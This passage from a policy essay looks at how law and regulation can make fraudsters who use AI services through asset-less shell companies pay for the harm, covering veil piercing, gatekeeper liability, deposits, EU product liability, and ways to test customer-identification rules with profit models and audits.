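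The Supreme Court sided with the FCC by eight votes to one on 4 June 2026, but its reasoning weakens the fines. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that the FCC's procedure is lawful because its orders do not bind anyone. A company has to pay only after the Justice Department has proved the case from scratch in court, where the company can have a jury. Until then no interest accrues, nobody can punish the company for not paying, and the FCC cannot hold the unpaid fine against it in other proceedings. That last point presumably limits the FCC's plan to hold up database filings from companies that owe it money, because a fine is not a debt until the case has been proved in court.

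A company with a reputation to protect may still pay to avoid a trial, but someone like Kramer is better off ignoring the order and waiting. The Justice Department has five years from the date of an order to sue, which gives it until September 2029 in Kramer's case. Six of the ten cases on the FCC's list of referrals rest on orders from 2021 or earlier, so the department can no longer sue in any of those six where it hasn't already.

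A drafter can avoid some of this by letting the agency bring its own collection cases. A Senate bill in the previous Congress, the FCC Legal Enforcement Act, would have given the Justice Department a set period to act and then let the FCC sue. The agency would need more lawyers, and even a prompt judgment against an empty company would be worth nothing. Collecting money in that case requires a law that makes someone else pay.

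### Disregarding the company

The most direct route is to pierce the corporate veil and make the owners pay. English courts seldom do this, as *Prest* showed. American tests vary by state, but usually have two parts. The claimant must show that the owner treated the company as an extension of themselves, for example by mixing its money with their own or leaving it with far too little capital. The claimant must also show that treating the owner and the company as legally separate would allow a fraud or a serious injustice.

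Claimants who get a court decision win more often than the doctrine's reputation suggests. Robert Thompson's *Piercing the Corporate Veil* (1991) found that courts had pierced the veil in about 40 per cent of roughly 1,600 American cases. Surprisingly, they did so less often for tort victims than for people who had signed contracts with the company. Peter Oh's *Veil-Piercing* (2010) covered 2,908 cases and found that tort victims succeeded more often than contract claimants, and that claimants succeeded most often in cases involving fraud.

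Both studies count decided cases, so they leave out everyone who gave up because the owner was hidden or had no money. Dunn would probably lose a veil-piercing case in most American courts, because Larkmoor had no capital and Dunn took its income the day it arrived. But the baker would have to find Dunn and pay a lawyer, perhaps to recover a few thousand dollars. Veil piercing is most useful against a known owner with assets, such as a profitable business that puts its riskiest AI work in a subsidiary with no money.

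Shavell argues that extending liability in this way reduces risk only to the extent that the people it reaches have their own assets and can control what the company does. Drafters should therefore be wary of making every shareholder liable, since a passive investor with 2 per cent of a company can do very little to stop its managers from misusing a model.

### Suing the people who direct the wrong

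A claimant can sue someone who personally committed the wrong without piercing the corporate veil. In FTC cases, courts commonly ask whether an individual took part in the deception or had authority to control it, and whether they knew about it or deliberately avoided knowing. The individual does not have to own shares. A drafter should copy this feature, because Dunn owns no shares in Larkmoor on paper.

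The FTC regularly takes this route. Since it set up the Do Not Call Registry in 2003, it has filed 173 lawsuits over unwanted sales calls against 570 companies and 449 individuals, an average of between two and three individuals per case. By January 2026 it had collected nearly $400 million. Much of the increase in that total since 2019 may come from a single defendant with plenty of money, the satellite television company Dish Network, which agreed in 2020 to pay the federal government $126 million.

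Naming individuals does not guarantee payment. Eight of the ten unpaid cases that the FCC has referred to the Justice Department name at least one person. People can be as judgment-proof as companies, and they can move their savings to relatives. But American bankruptcy law does not normally release people from debts for fraud, so a claim against Dunn can last for years, while a claim against Larkmoor is useless once the company is gone.

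Prison can deter people who have no assets to lose, though Shavell notes that it is costly for society. It also requires stronger proof and a prosecutor willing to take the case. Prosecutors took on Zeitlin's call centres, but they are unlikely to pursue every operation of Dunn's size.

### Making gatekeepers liable

If the wrongdoer cannot pay, the law can threaten to penalize a gatekeeper, meaning a business that the wrongdoer needs. Reinier Kraakman's *Gatekeepers* (1986) sets out when this works. The misconduct must be serious, and penalties on the wrongdoers must have failed to deter it. The gatekeeper must have too little reason of its own to intervene. It must be able to stop the misconduct reliably, even though the wrongdoer will look for another supplier. It must also be able to detect the misconduct at a reasonable cost.

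AI providers meet some of these conditions better than others. Ordinary penalties fail against empty companies, and a provider paid in advance loses little when a customer commits fraud. A provider can also end an account immediately, but refusing service achieves little if the customer can do the job as well with an open model. Some misuse is easy to detect, such as an account placing thousands of calls in cloned voices, but a provider cannot easily tell a false invoice from a real one.

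Gatekeeper liability can follow one of three tests. Under strict liability, the provider pays whenever a customer does harm. Under a knowledge test, it pays only if it knew or deliberately avoided knowing. Under a negligence test, it pays if it skipped a reasonable check. American telemarketing law uses the knowledge test. It forbids anyone to give substantial help to a caller while knowing, or consciously avoiding knowing, that the caller is breaking the law.

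The FTC has used this rule against internet telephone carriers and companies that supply dialling software. It credits its enforcement work, including these cases, with keeping robocall complaints well below their 2017 peak. The trend has recently turned, however, with Do Not Call complaints rising to more than 2.6 million in the agency's 2025 financial year.

Gatekeepers may also lack the money to pay. In January 2024 the Justice Department settled with a carrier it accused of helping to deliver billions of illegal robocalls. The settlement included a $10 million penalty, but the government suspended payment because the carrier could not afford it. AI resellers could easily be in the same position, so a rule that lets a large provider pass all its liability to them would often leave victims with another company that cannot pay.

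### Required insurance and deposits

Few people with small assets will buy insurance voluntarily. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 insures against a loss of $100,000, and 70 per cent of the premium covers losses that this person would never have had to pay. For the actor with $10,000 and a possible loss of $1 million, the proportion is 99 per cent.

The law can make insurance compulsory, as most American states do for drivers. The premium puts a price on the risk, and anyone whose activity isn't worth the premium will give it up. This works well if insurers can see how careful their customers are and charge accordingly. Shavell shows that if they cannot, compulsory insurance can make matters worse, because a fully insured actor no longer has even its own $10,000 at stake.

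Insurance is better suited to careless deployers than to dishonest ones. An insurer could check whether a company that uses AI to telephone customers keeps records and has a person review complaints, but it would have a much harder time learning that a new policyholder intends fraud. Liability policies also commonly exclude deliberate wrongdoing, so Larkmoor's insurer could refuse to pay the baker unless the law required it to compensate victims first and seek the money from Larkmoor afterwards.

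Another option is to require a minimum amount of capital. Shavell objects that this shuts out people who could afford to pay for the harm they cause on average. He gives the example of a chemical plant that might cause millions of dollars of damage but has an expected damage of about $100,000. A $2 million asset requirement would exclude some operators who would gladly pay the $100,000. Two decades later, in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) warned again that such rules may keep out people with few assets.

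A deposit or bond is a smaller version of the same idea. With a bond, a surety company charges the business a fee and promises to pay up to a fixed sum if the business breaks the rules, so the surety has its own reason to investigate the business. Congress is considering bonds for telephone carriers in the Foreign Robocall Elimination Act. Senator Markey's office, in *Senate Passes Markey Amendments to Crack Down on Illegal Robocalls*, presents the bond of up to $100,000 as a way to stop "sham providers" from registering in the FCC's database. According to MS Law Group's *Proposed Robocall Legislation Signals Tougher Enforcement Ahead*, established carriers with a good record would be exempt.

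The Senate passed the bill unanimously, Senator Welch's office announced on 5 August in *Senate Passes Welch, Budd's Bipartisan Bill to Crack Down on Foreign Robocalls* (2026). In the House, a subcommittee voted on 1 September to send a companion bill to the full committee, the latest step listed on FastDemocracy's page for the *Foreign Robocall Elimination Act* (2025). Nobody can yet say how well the bonds would work. Each bond would be small compared with the $2 million fine that the FCC first proposed for Lingo, but the owner of a phoenix carrier would need a new one for each new company. The Congressional Research Service warns that the cost could strain small carriers.

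A similar deposit could apply to high-risk AI services. Suppose a customer must deposit $5,000 before using cloned voices for automated calls, and each of Dunn's companies brings in $40,000 before the provider closes its account. Losing the deposit costs Dunn an eighth of the takings, which is not enough to end the fraud. An honest customer gets the deposit back and loses only the interest, about $250 a year at 5 per cent. The main benefit may be evidence, because if the deposit has to come from a bank account in the declared owner's name, Dunn can no longer pay with a prepaid card and has to move $5,000 through the acquaintance's account each time.

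The provider should not decide alone when a customer forfeits a deposit, particularly if it keeps the money. An independent body could hold the deposits, hear objections and pay victims.

### Giving the victim someone else to sue

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products, whether or not they were careless. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. If claimants cannot reach the manufacturer, the directive makes other parties liable instead.

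| Situation | Whom the victim can sue |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer is outside the EU | The importer, or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU |
| It has no importer or representative in the EU | The fulfilment company that stores, packs or dispatches the product |
| The victim cannot identify any of these in the EU | A distributor that fails, within one month of being asked, to name one of them or its own supplier |
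| The victim bought through an online marketplace and cannot identify any of these | The marketplace, if it appeared to be supplying the product itself |

Under the rule for distributors, a shop can avoid liability by naming the business that supplied it, so it has a strong reason to keep good records and avoid anonymous suppliers. An early version of this rule, in the EU's 1985 directive on product liability, gave suppliers a "reasonable time" to name the producer.

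A rule for AI resellers could use the same method. A reseller that received a valid request about harmful use would have a few days to name its customer. If it could not, it would be liable as if it were the deployer. It should also have to show that it made the required ownership checks, because otherwise it could avoid liability by naming Larkmoor.

The directive itself would not help the baker, because it lets individuals claim for injury, property damage and data loss, but not for purely financial losses such as money paid on a false invoice. It is also aimed at defective products, and a model that writes a convincing invoice on request may be working as its maker intended. Developers who supply free and open-source software outside any commercial activity are exempt.

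Substitute defendants must be in the EU, but the directive does not require them to have any money. A foreign manufacturer could sell through an importer with few assets, leaving a victim with a local defendant but nothing to collect. When the liable companies are insolvent or no longer exist, the directive allows member states to use compensation funds but does not require them to create any. Such a fund pays victims but deters no one unless the businesses that create the risk have to finance it.

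### The case against charging AI providers

The big AI companies have the most money of all the possible defendants and are the easiest to find. They object that they sell a general tool, and that nobody sues a typewriter manufacturer over a forged letter. The comparison is fair for a model that people download and run themselves, but weaker for a hosted model. The provider of a hosted model runs every request on computers it owns or rents and can stop serving a customer at any moment, while a typewriter manufacturer has no such control after the sale.

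A more serious concern is over-blocking, where providers turn away honest customers to avoid liability for fraudulent ones. Suppose a provider earns $50 a year from a typical small business, and one such customer in 10,000 uses the service to cause $1 million of harm. If the provider had to pay for all of it, each small customer would cost it $100 a year on average. It would have to triple its margin or turn small businesses away, probably starting with new companies, foreign ones and anyone with unusual documents.

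A negligence rule greatly reduces this danger. If the provider is liable only when it skips a specified check, and the check costs $10, it can keep the customer and still make $40. It also has a strong reason to do the check properly, since doing so removes its liability. The drawback is that victims bear the loss whenever a fraudster passes the check. A drafter could combine the rule with a small charge on high-risk services to finance a compensation fund. With the same invented figures, covering all the harm would cost $100 per customer, so the fund could pay only part of each loss unless the charge were spread more widely.

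Providers can also limit service without refusing it entirely. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, argue that the interfaces connecting AI agents to other software can limit what those agents do. Similarly, a provider unsure about Larkmoor could keep the account open but withhold the riskiest services, as under activity-based coverage.

Liability could also strengthen the largest companies. A compliance department that costs $500,000 a year adds 50 cents per customer for a provider with a million customers, but $100 for one with 5,000. Shared checking services would narrow the gap, and the law could cap a provider's liability at some multiple of what it earned from the account. But a cap that is too low brings back Shavell's problem in another form. If the provider earned $200 from Larkmoor and the law capped its liability at ten times that, it would weigh the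 cost of checking against a maximum liability of $2,000, however much the baker and the other victims had lost.

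## Testing an identification rule before relying on it

Checks, cut-offs, penalties and deposits all affect how much a fraudster can expect to earn. A drafter can therefore start judging a rule by working out what one of Dunn's companies would earn under it, then check whether its text blocks the usual ways around it. Once providers are applying the rule, the drafter can send them test customers and count the results.

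### What one company earns

Dunn's profit from a single company is roughly:

profit = bT − c − q × min(F, w)

- b is the daily gain from the fraud
- T is the number of days until the provider cuts the company off
- c is the cost of forming the company and passing the checks
- q is the chance that somebody enforces a penalty
- F is the penalty
- w is the value of the assets within reach, including any deposit

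The formula uses min(F, w), the smaller of F and w, because nobody can lose more than they own, as Shavell argued. If the profit is positive, Dunn forms another company.

Suppose, for illustration, that Larkmoor brings in $2,000 a day for 30 days, costs $1,500 to set up and has $500 in the bank. Suppose also that there is a 30 per cent chance that someone enforces a $1 million penalty.

| Change to the rule | Calculation | Profit |
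|---|---|---|
| None | $60,000 − $1,500 − (0.3 × $500) | $58,350 |
| Penalty of $10 million | $60,000 − $1,500 − (0.3 × $500) | $58,350 |
| Penalty enforced every time | $60,000 − $1,500 − $500 | $58,000 |
| Cut-off after 2 days | $4,000 − $1,500 − (0.3 × $500) | $2,350 |
| Deposit of $25,000 | $60,000 − $1,500 − (0.3 × $25,500) | $50,850 |
| Deposit of $25,000 and cut-off after 2 days | $4,000 − $1,500 − (0.3 × $25,500) | −$5,150 |

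Making the penalty ten times larger changes nothing, and making enforcement certain costs Dunn only another $350. Without a deposit, the provider would have to cut Larkmoor off within about 20 hours to make Larkmoor unprofitable, but the $25,000 deposit extends that deadline to about four and a half days.

The two-day cut-off would be less effective in practice than it looks in the table, because Dunn can repeat the fraud. It reduces the profit per company by 96 per cent, but fifteen companies in a row, each lasting two days, would earn $35,250 in a month, only 40 per cent less than one company that lasted the whole month. If Dunn needed five days to replace each company, the monthly total would fall to about $10,000. A limit like OpenAI's on how often one person can verify a new organisation is therefore more useful than the formula suggests, although Dunn could get round it by preparing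 several companies in advance.

The deposit can also be smaller than $25,000, since with a two-day cut-off $8,000 is enough to turn the profit into a loss of $50. Even that may be more than necessary, because the formula uses the same value of q for fines and deposits, and an independent body that already holds the money should be able to keep it much more easily than a court could collect a fine. If that body kept the deposit in nine cases out of ten, about $2,700 would be enough.

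### What the formula leaves out

A state-backed user may not need to make a profit. An intelligence service that wants a company's secrets will accept a loss of $5,150, so a rule that would stop Dunn may have no effect on the service. For someone using a stolen account, c is the price of the stolen key, and any deposit belongs to the victim, so a larger deposit would punish the victim instead of the thief.

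The formula also treats each company separately, but if providers share a list of banned customers, losing one account makes it harder to open another with any of them. An honest firm that one provider bans by mistake may also lose access to all of them.

The formula does not account for honest customers. Suppose there are 1,000 of them for every operator like Dunn, and each could otherwise earn 5 per cent a year on the money deposited. A $25,000 deposit would cost them $1.25 million a year in total, which is more than the $730,000 a year that Dunn would take at most by running one company after another. An $8,000 deposit would cost honest customers $400,000 a year, and more small firms could afford it.

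The daily gain may not be steady either. *INFERMAL* (Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues, 2025) studied 14,474 web addresses that criminals had registered for phishing, which means tricking people into giving away passwords on fake sites. The addresses came from 31 registrars, the companies that sell them. How quickly a registrar took phishing sites down had almost no bearing on how many it attracted. Sites that the researchers did not report lasted 61 minutes on average, and a site can collect valuable passwords even in a short time.

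That result is limited because the researchers measured time from when a site appeared on a blocklist, not from when it began to deceive people, and counted only sites that came down within a month. Still, the result suggests that a faster cut-off achieves little if most of the money arrives in the first hour. Dunn's income is steadier, but Dunn could respond to a two-day cut-off by placing a month's calls in two days. A low limit on calls from new accounts would prevent this.

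### Five designs and five manoeuvres

A drafter also has to know which evasions a rule would stop. The table rates five designs, based on judgement rather than measurement. "Verified company" means the provider finds the company in an official register. "Verified human owner" means it also checks the identity of the person the company names as its owner. "Grouping of affiliates" applies limits and bans to all companies with the same owner. In the last design, a provider that skips a specified check is liable for the harm, and customers pay a deposit before using high-risk services.

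| Design | Exempt form | New shell | Nominee | Reseller | Return after a ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declared name | No obstacle | No obstacle | No obstacle | No obstacle | No obstacle; Dunn types a new name |
| Verified company | Weak; confirms the legal form but not whether it is genuine | Weak; the shell really is registered | No obstacle | Weak; identifies only the reseller | Weak; the new company has a clean record |
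| Verified human owner | No obstacle if the rule excuses the customer | Moderate; gives investigators a person to question | Weak, unless the provider also examines control | Weak, unless resellers must run the same check | Moderate; Dunn needs a new nominee |
| Grouping of affiliates | Moderate against splitting a business to stay small; otherwise no obstacle | Moderate; counts shells with the same known owner together | Weak; groups companies under the wrong person | Weak, unless resellers report their customers | Strong if Dunn reuses a nominee; weak if not |
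| Provider liability with a deposit | No obstacle if the rule excuses the customer | Strong if the cut-off is also fast | Moderate; Dunn must trust the nominee with the deposit | Strong if a reseller must name its customer or pay | Moderate; each return needs another deposit |

None of the designs does much about exempt forms, because an exempt customer never goes through the check. Grouping works only alongside the owner check. The deposit is the only measure that costs Dunn money even when the provider never learns who Dunn is.

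A reviewer can test a draft against the table by looking for the words that would stop each manoeuvre. The 2024 cloud proposal, for example, had provisions for owners and resellers but none for a domestic shell. Vague phrases such as "reasonable steps" should not count.

### Posing as a customer

A regulator can test a rule by sending in applicants who should fail. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, has done this three times with companies seeking radioactive materials. In 2007 its investigators obtained a licence for an invented company, then altered the licence to arrange larger purchases.

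GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016) describes the second test. Investigators set up three companies, rented empty premises for each and applied for licences. Officials visited all three sites and asked enough questions to stop two of the applications. The official at the third accepted the investigators' assurances, and that company got its licence. It then arranged several small purchases that together came to a more dangerous quantity than the licence was meant to allow.

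The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) later tightened its guidance on site visits, so GAO avoided them in its third test. It created five shell companies with websites, rented no premises and forged licences from images it found online. NRC's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation* explains that two sellers accepted the forgeries, while a third order failed because the licence was identified as fraudulent. GAO had recommended in 2016 that sellers confirm these licences with the regulator. The NRC's commissioners split 2–2 on a draft rule in 2024, and as of March 2026 sellers of materials in this category still did not have to make that check.

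An audit of AI providers should change its methods in the same way. If every test uses the same kind of nominee, providers will learn to spot that kind, and their results will improve while other routes stay open.

The auditor could form real companies, as Findley and colleagues did to test banks, and recruit volunteers to act as nominees. Some applications would include one randomly chosen warning sign, such as a nominee owner or an address that a banned customer had used. Others would come from ordinary new firms, so the auditor could compare how the provider treated the two groups. In their first study of company sellers, Findley and colleagues waited at least three months before approaching the same firm again, to avoid detection.

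Some test accounts should be old. When Nosyk and colleagues tried to buy a web address containing a famous brand name, one registrar blocked their new account but let them add the address to the basket from an older one. An AI provider that trusts older accounts more would be easier to deceive with a shelf company.

Once an account is open, the auditor can have the model call telephone numbers that the auditor owns, using a volunteer's cloned voice, and time how long the provider takes to intervene. After a ban, the auditor can apply again with the same nominee, then with a new nominee and the old payment card, and finally with details unconnected to the banned account, to see which connections the provider notices. Providers' terms may forbid such tests, so the rule should authorise them and stop providers from suing the auditors.

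A few test applications can reveal a weakness but cannot show how common it is. If a provider rejects all 30 test shells, its true acceptance rate could still be nearly 10 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. Regulators should therefore be careful about publishing a ranking of providers after three or four attempts at each.

### Measuring the cost of getting in

The value of c is fairly easy to find for some checks, because people openly sell ways to pass them. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* introduces an index of what sellers charge to get a fake account through a text-message check. Over the year to July 2025, the average price was $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, but $0.26 in the United States and $0.10 in the United Kingdom. The researchers attribute the high prices to the cost of SIM cards and to rules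 requiring photo ID.

These prices need adjusting for failed attempts. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, one large seller's service worked 21 per cent of the time and another's more than 90 per cent. If a seller charges $0.26, gives no refunds and succeeds 21 per cent of the time, each working account costs about $1.24. A regulator could collect similar prices for verified AI accounts before and after a rule takes effect. If the price does not rise, the new check is probably a weak obstacle.

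If nobody openly sells a way past a check, a regulator could count how many firms a customer must approach, on average, to get an offer without identification. Findley and colleagues call this the "Dodgy Shopping Count". It counts silence as a refusal, which makes sense from Dunn's point of view but may make firms that are just slow to answer email look stricter than they are.

### Cut-offs and returns

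A provider's average time to cut-off is misleading if it covers only closed accounts, because it omits every fraud the provider has not noticed. The average may also rise when the provider gets better at finding old frauds. Test accounts avoid these problems because the auditor knows when the misuse of each one began. For real accounts, providers should measure from the first harmful act, not the first complaint, and the regulator should also ask how long the slowest tenth of cases took.

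The rate of return is the share of banned operators who get another account within, say, 90 days. The most useful precedent is American trucking, where companies with bad safety records sometimes register again under new names. Officials call them "chameleon carriers". The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which registers trucking companies, could not investigate all of the tens of thousands of new applicants each year.

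GAO's *Motor Carrier Safety* (2012) therefore searched the registration data for applicants whose details matched those of an earlier company that had a reason to hide, such as past safety violations. It found 759 such applicants in 2005 and 1,136 in 2010. It then checked whether the method picked out dangerous companies. Of the applicants it flagged, 18 per cent were later involved in severe crashes, compared with 6 per cent of other new applicants.

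The second condition is worth copying because many honest companies share an address or telephone number, but fewer share one with a company that had a reason to disappear. GAO's method still identifies only suspects, and it misses anyone who changes every detail. A regulator using it should also compare the number of matches with the number of bans, because banning more companies will probably lead more to try to return.

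### Counting honest applicants refused

The same agency has published unusually detailed results from a check on people. Since April 2025 it has worked with a contractor to compare applicants' faces with their identity documents. FMCSA (2026) reported in slides presented in March that 89 per cent of users passed, 7 per cent failed and 4 per cent never finished.

In total, 7,979 people failed. FMCSA classed 2,290 of them, or 29 per cent, as likely fraud because the document was invalid or the face did not match. The other 5,689 were about 5 per cent of all users. Some of these were probably fraudsters too, since the next category includes licences that looked AI-generated. Others may have been honest drivers with a poor camera or a worn document.

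FMCSA could narrow this down by counting how many people failed online and then passed in person at one of its contractor's 245 enrolment centres. An AI provider could do the same by offering a live interview to applicants who fail online. It should also follow up a sample of people who gave up halfway, because honest applicants who abandon a confusing form are not counted as refusals. The 89 per cent pass rate does not measure how many nominees passed.

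### Finding out whether the check made the difference

Nobody appears to have published an evaluation that uses these measures to test customer checks at cloud or AI companies. The bank experiments provide no figures for cut-offs or returns. The study of web addresses is probably the closest substitute, because registrars also sell a cheap service online to customers they never meet.

| Registrar's practice | Associated difference in phishing addresses |
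|---|---|
| Strict limits on who may register | 63% fewer |
| Checking an email address or telephone number before the sale | 70% fewer |
| Accepting bank transfers | 74% fewer |
| Accepting cryptocurrency | 30% more |
| Each $1 of discount | 49% more |
| Letting software open accounts or register addresses | 401% more |

These results are encouraging for even simple checks and favour taking deposits from a bank account, but they compare registrars that differ in many other ways. The study also found 81 per cent fewer phishing addresses where registrars offered free security certificates, although phishers had reason to want them. Some other difference between the registrars may explain that figure, and could explain the other results too.

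The limits on who can register may also have put off honest customers. Nosyk and colleagues compared phishing addresses with ordinary ones and found that such limits lowered the odds that an address was malicious by only about 19 per cent. If the limits had deterred only criminals, that figure should have been much closer to 63 per cent.

Criminals may avoid an identification rule by switching providers. When China's registry tightened its requirements for addresses ending in .cn and raised the minimum price from about 15 cents to $10, spammers moved to other endings. The registry's own figures would have shown a large improvement, but they would not have counted the spammers who moved. A regulator should therefore measure misuse across all providers, including those its rule does not cover.

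Random assignment would give a clearer answer. For the first six months, providers could apply the new check to a randomly chosen half of the applicants for high-risk services, then compare misuse and refusals in the two halves. Fraudsters could reapply until they landed in the half without the new check, so providers would have to assign any repeat applicant they recognised to the same half as before.

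FMCSA is now trying a combined check on a large scale. According to its 29 April notice (FMCSA, 2026), its new registration system, Motus, verifies both the person and the company, including the company's ownership structure, for new applicants and about 800,000 existing registrants. In May the US Department of Transportation said "the days of cycling registration numbers are over" for bad actors.

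The early difficulties have fallen on ordinary companies. Heavy Duty Trucking's *FMCSA Pauses Biennial-Update Enforcement Amid Motus Transition* (2026) reports that by September the agency had stopped enforcing routine updates due from 1 June while it stabilised the system. The agency also had to warn carriers about phishing sites that imitated Motus. FMCSA could repeat GAO's count to find out whether fewer chameleons are getting through.

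Congress may order that count. The House Transportation Committee (2026) has published an amendment, drafted in May, that would give GAO a year to estimate how many chameleon carriers are on the roads and how common they have been since GAO's 2012 report. An AI rule could require a similar count from the start, with the first taken before the rule takes effect as a baseline for later counts.
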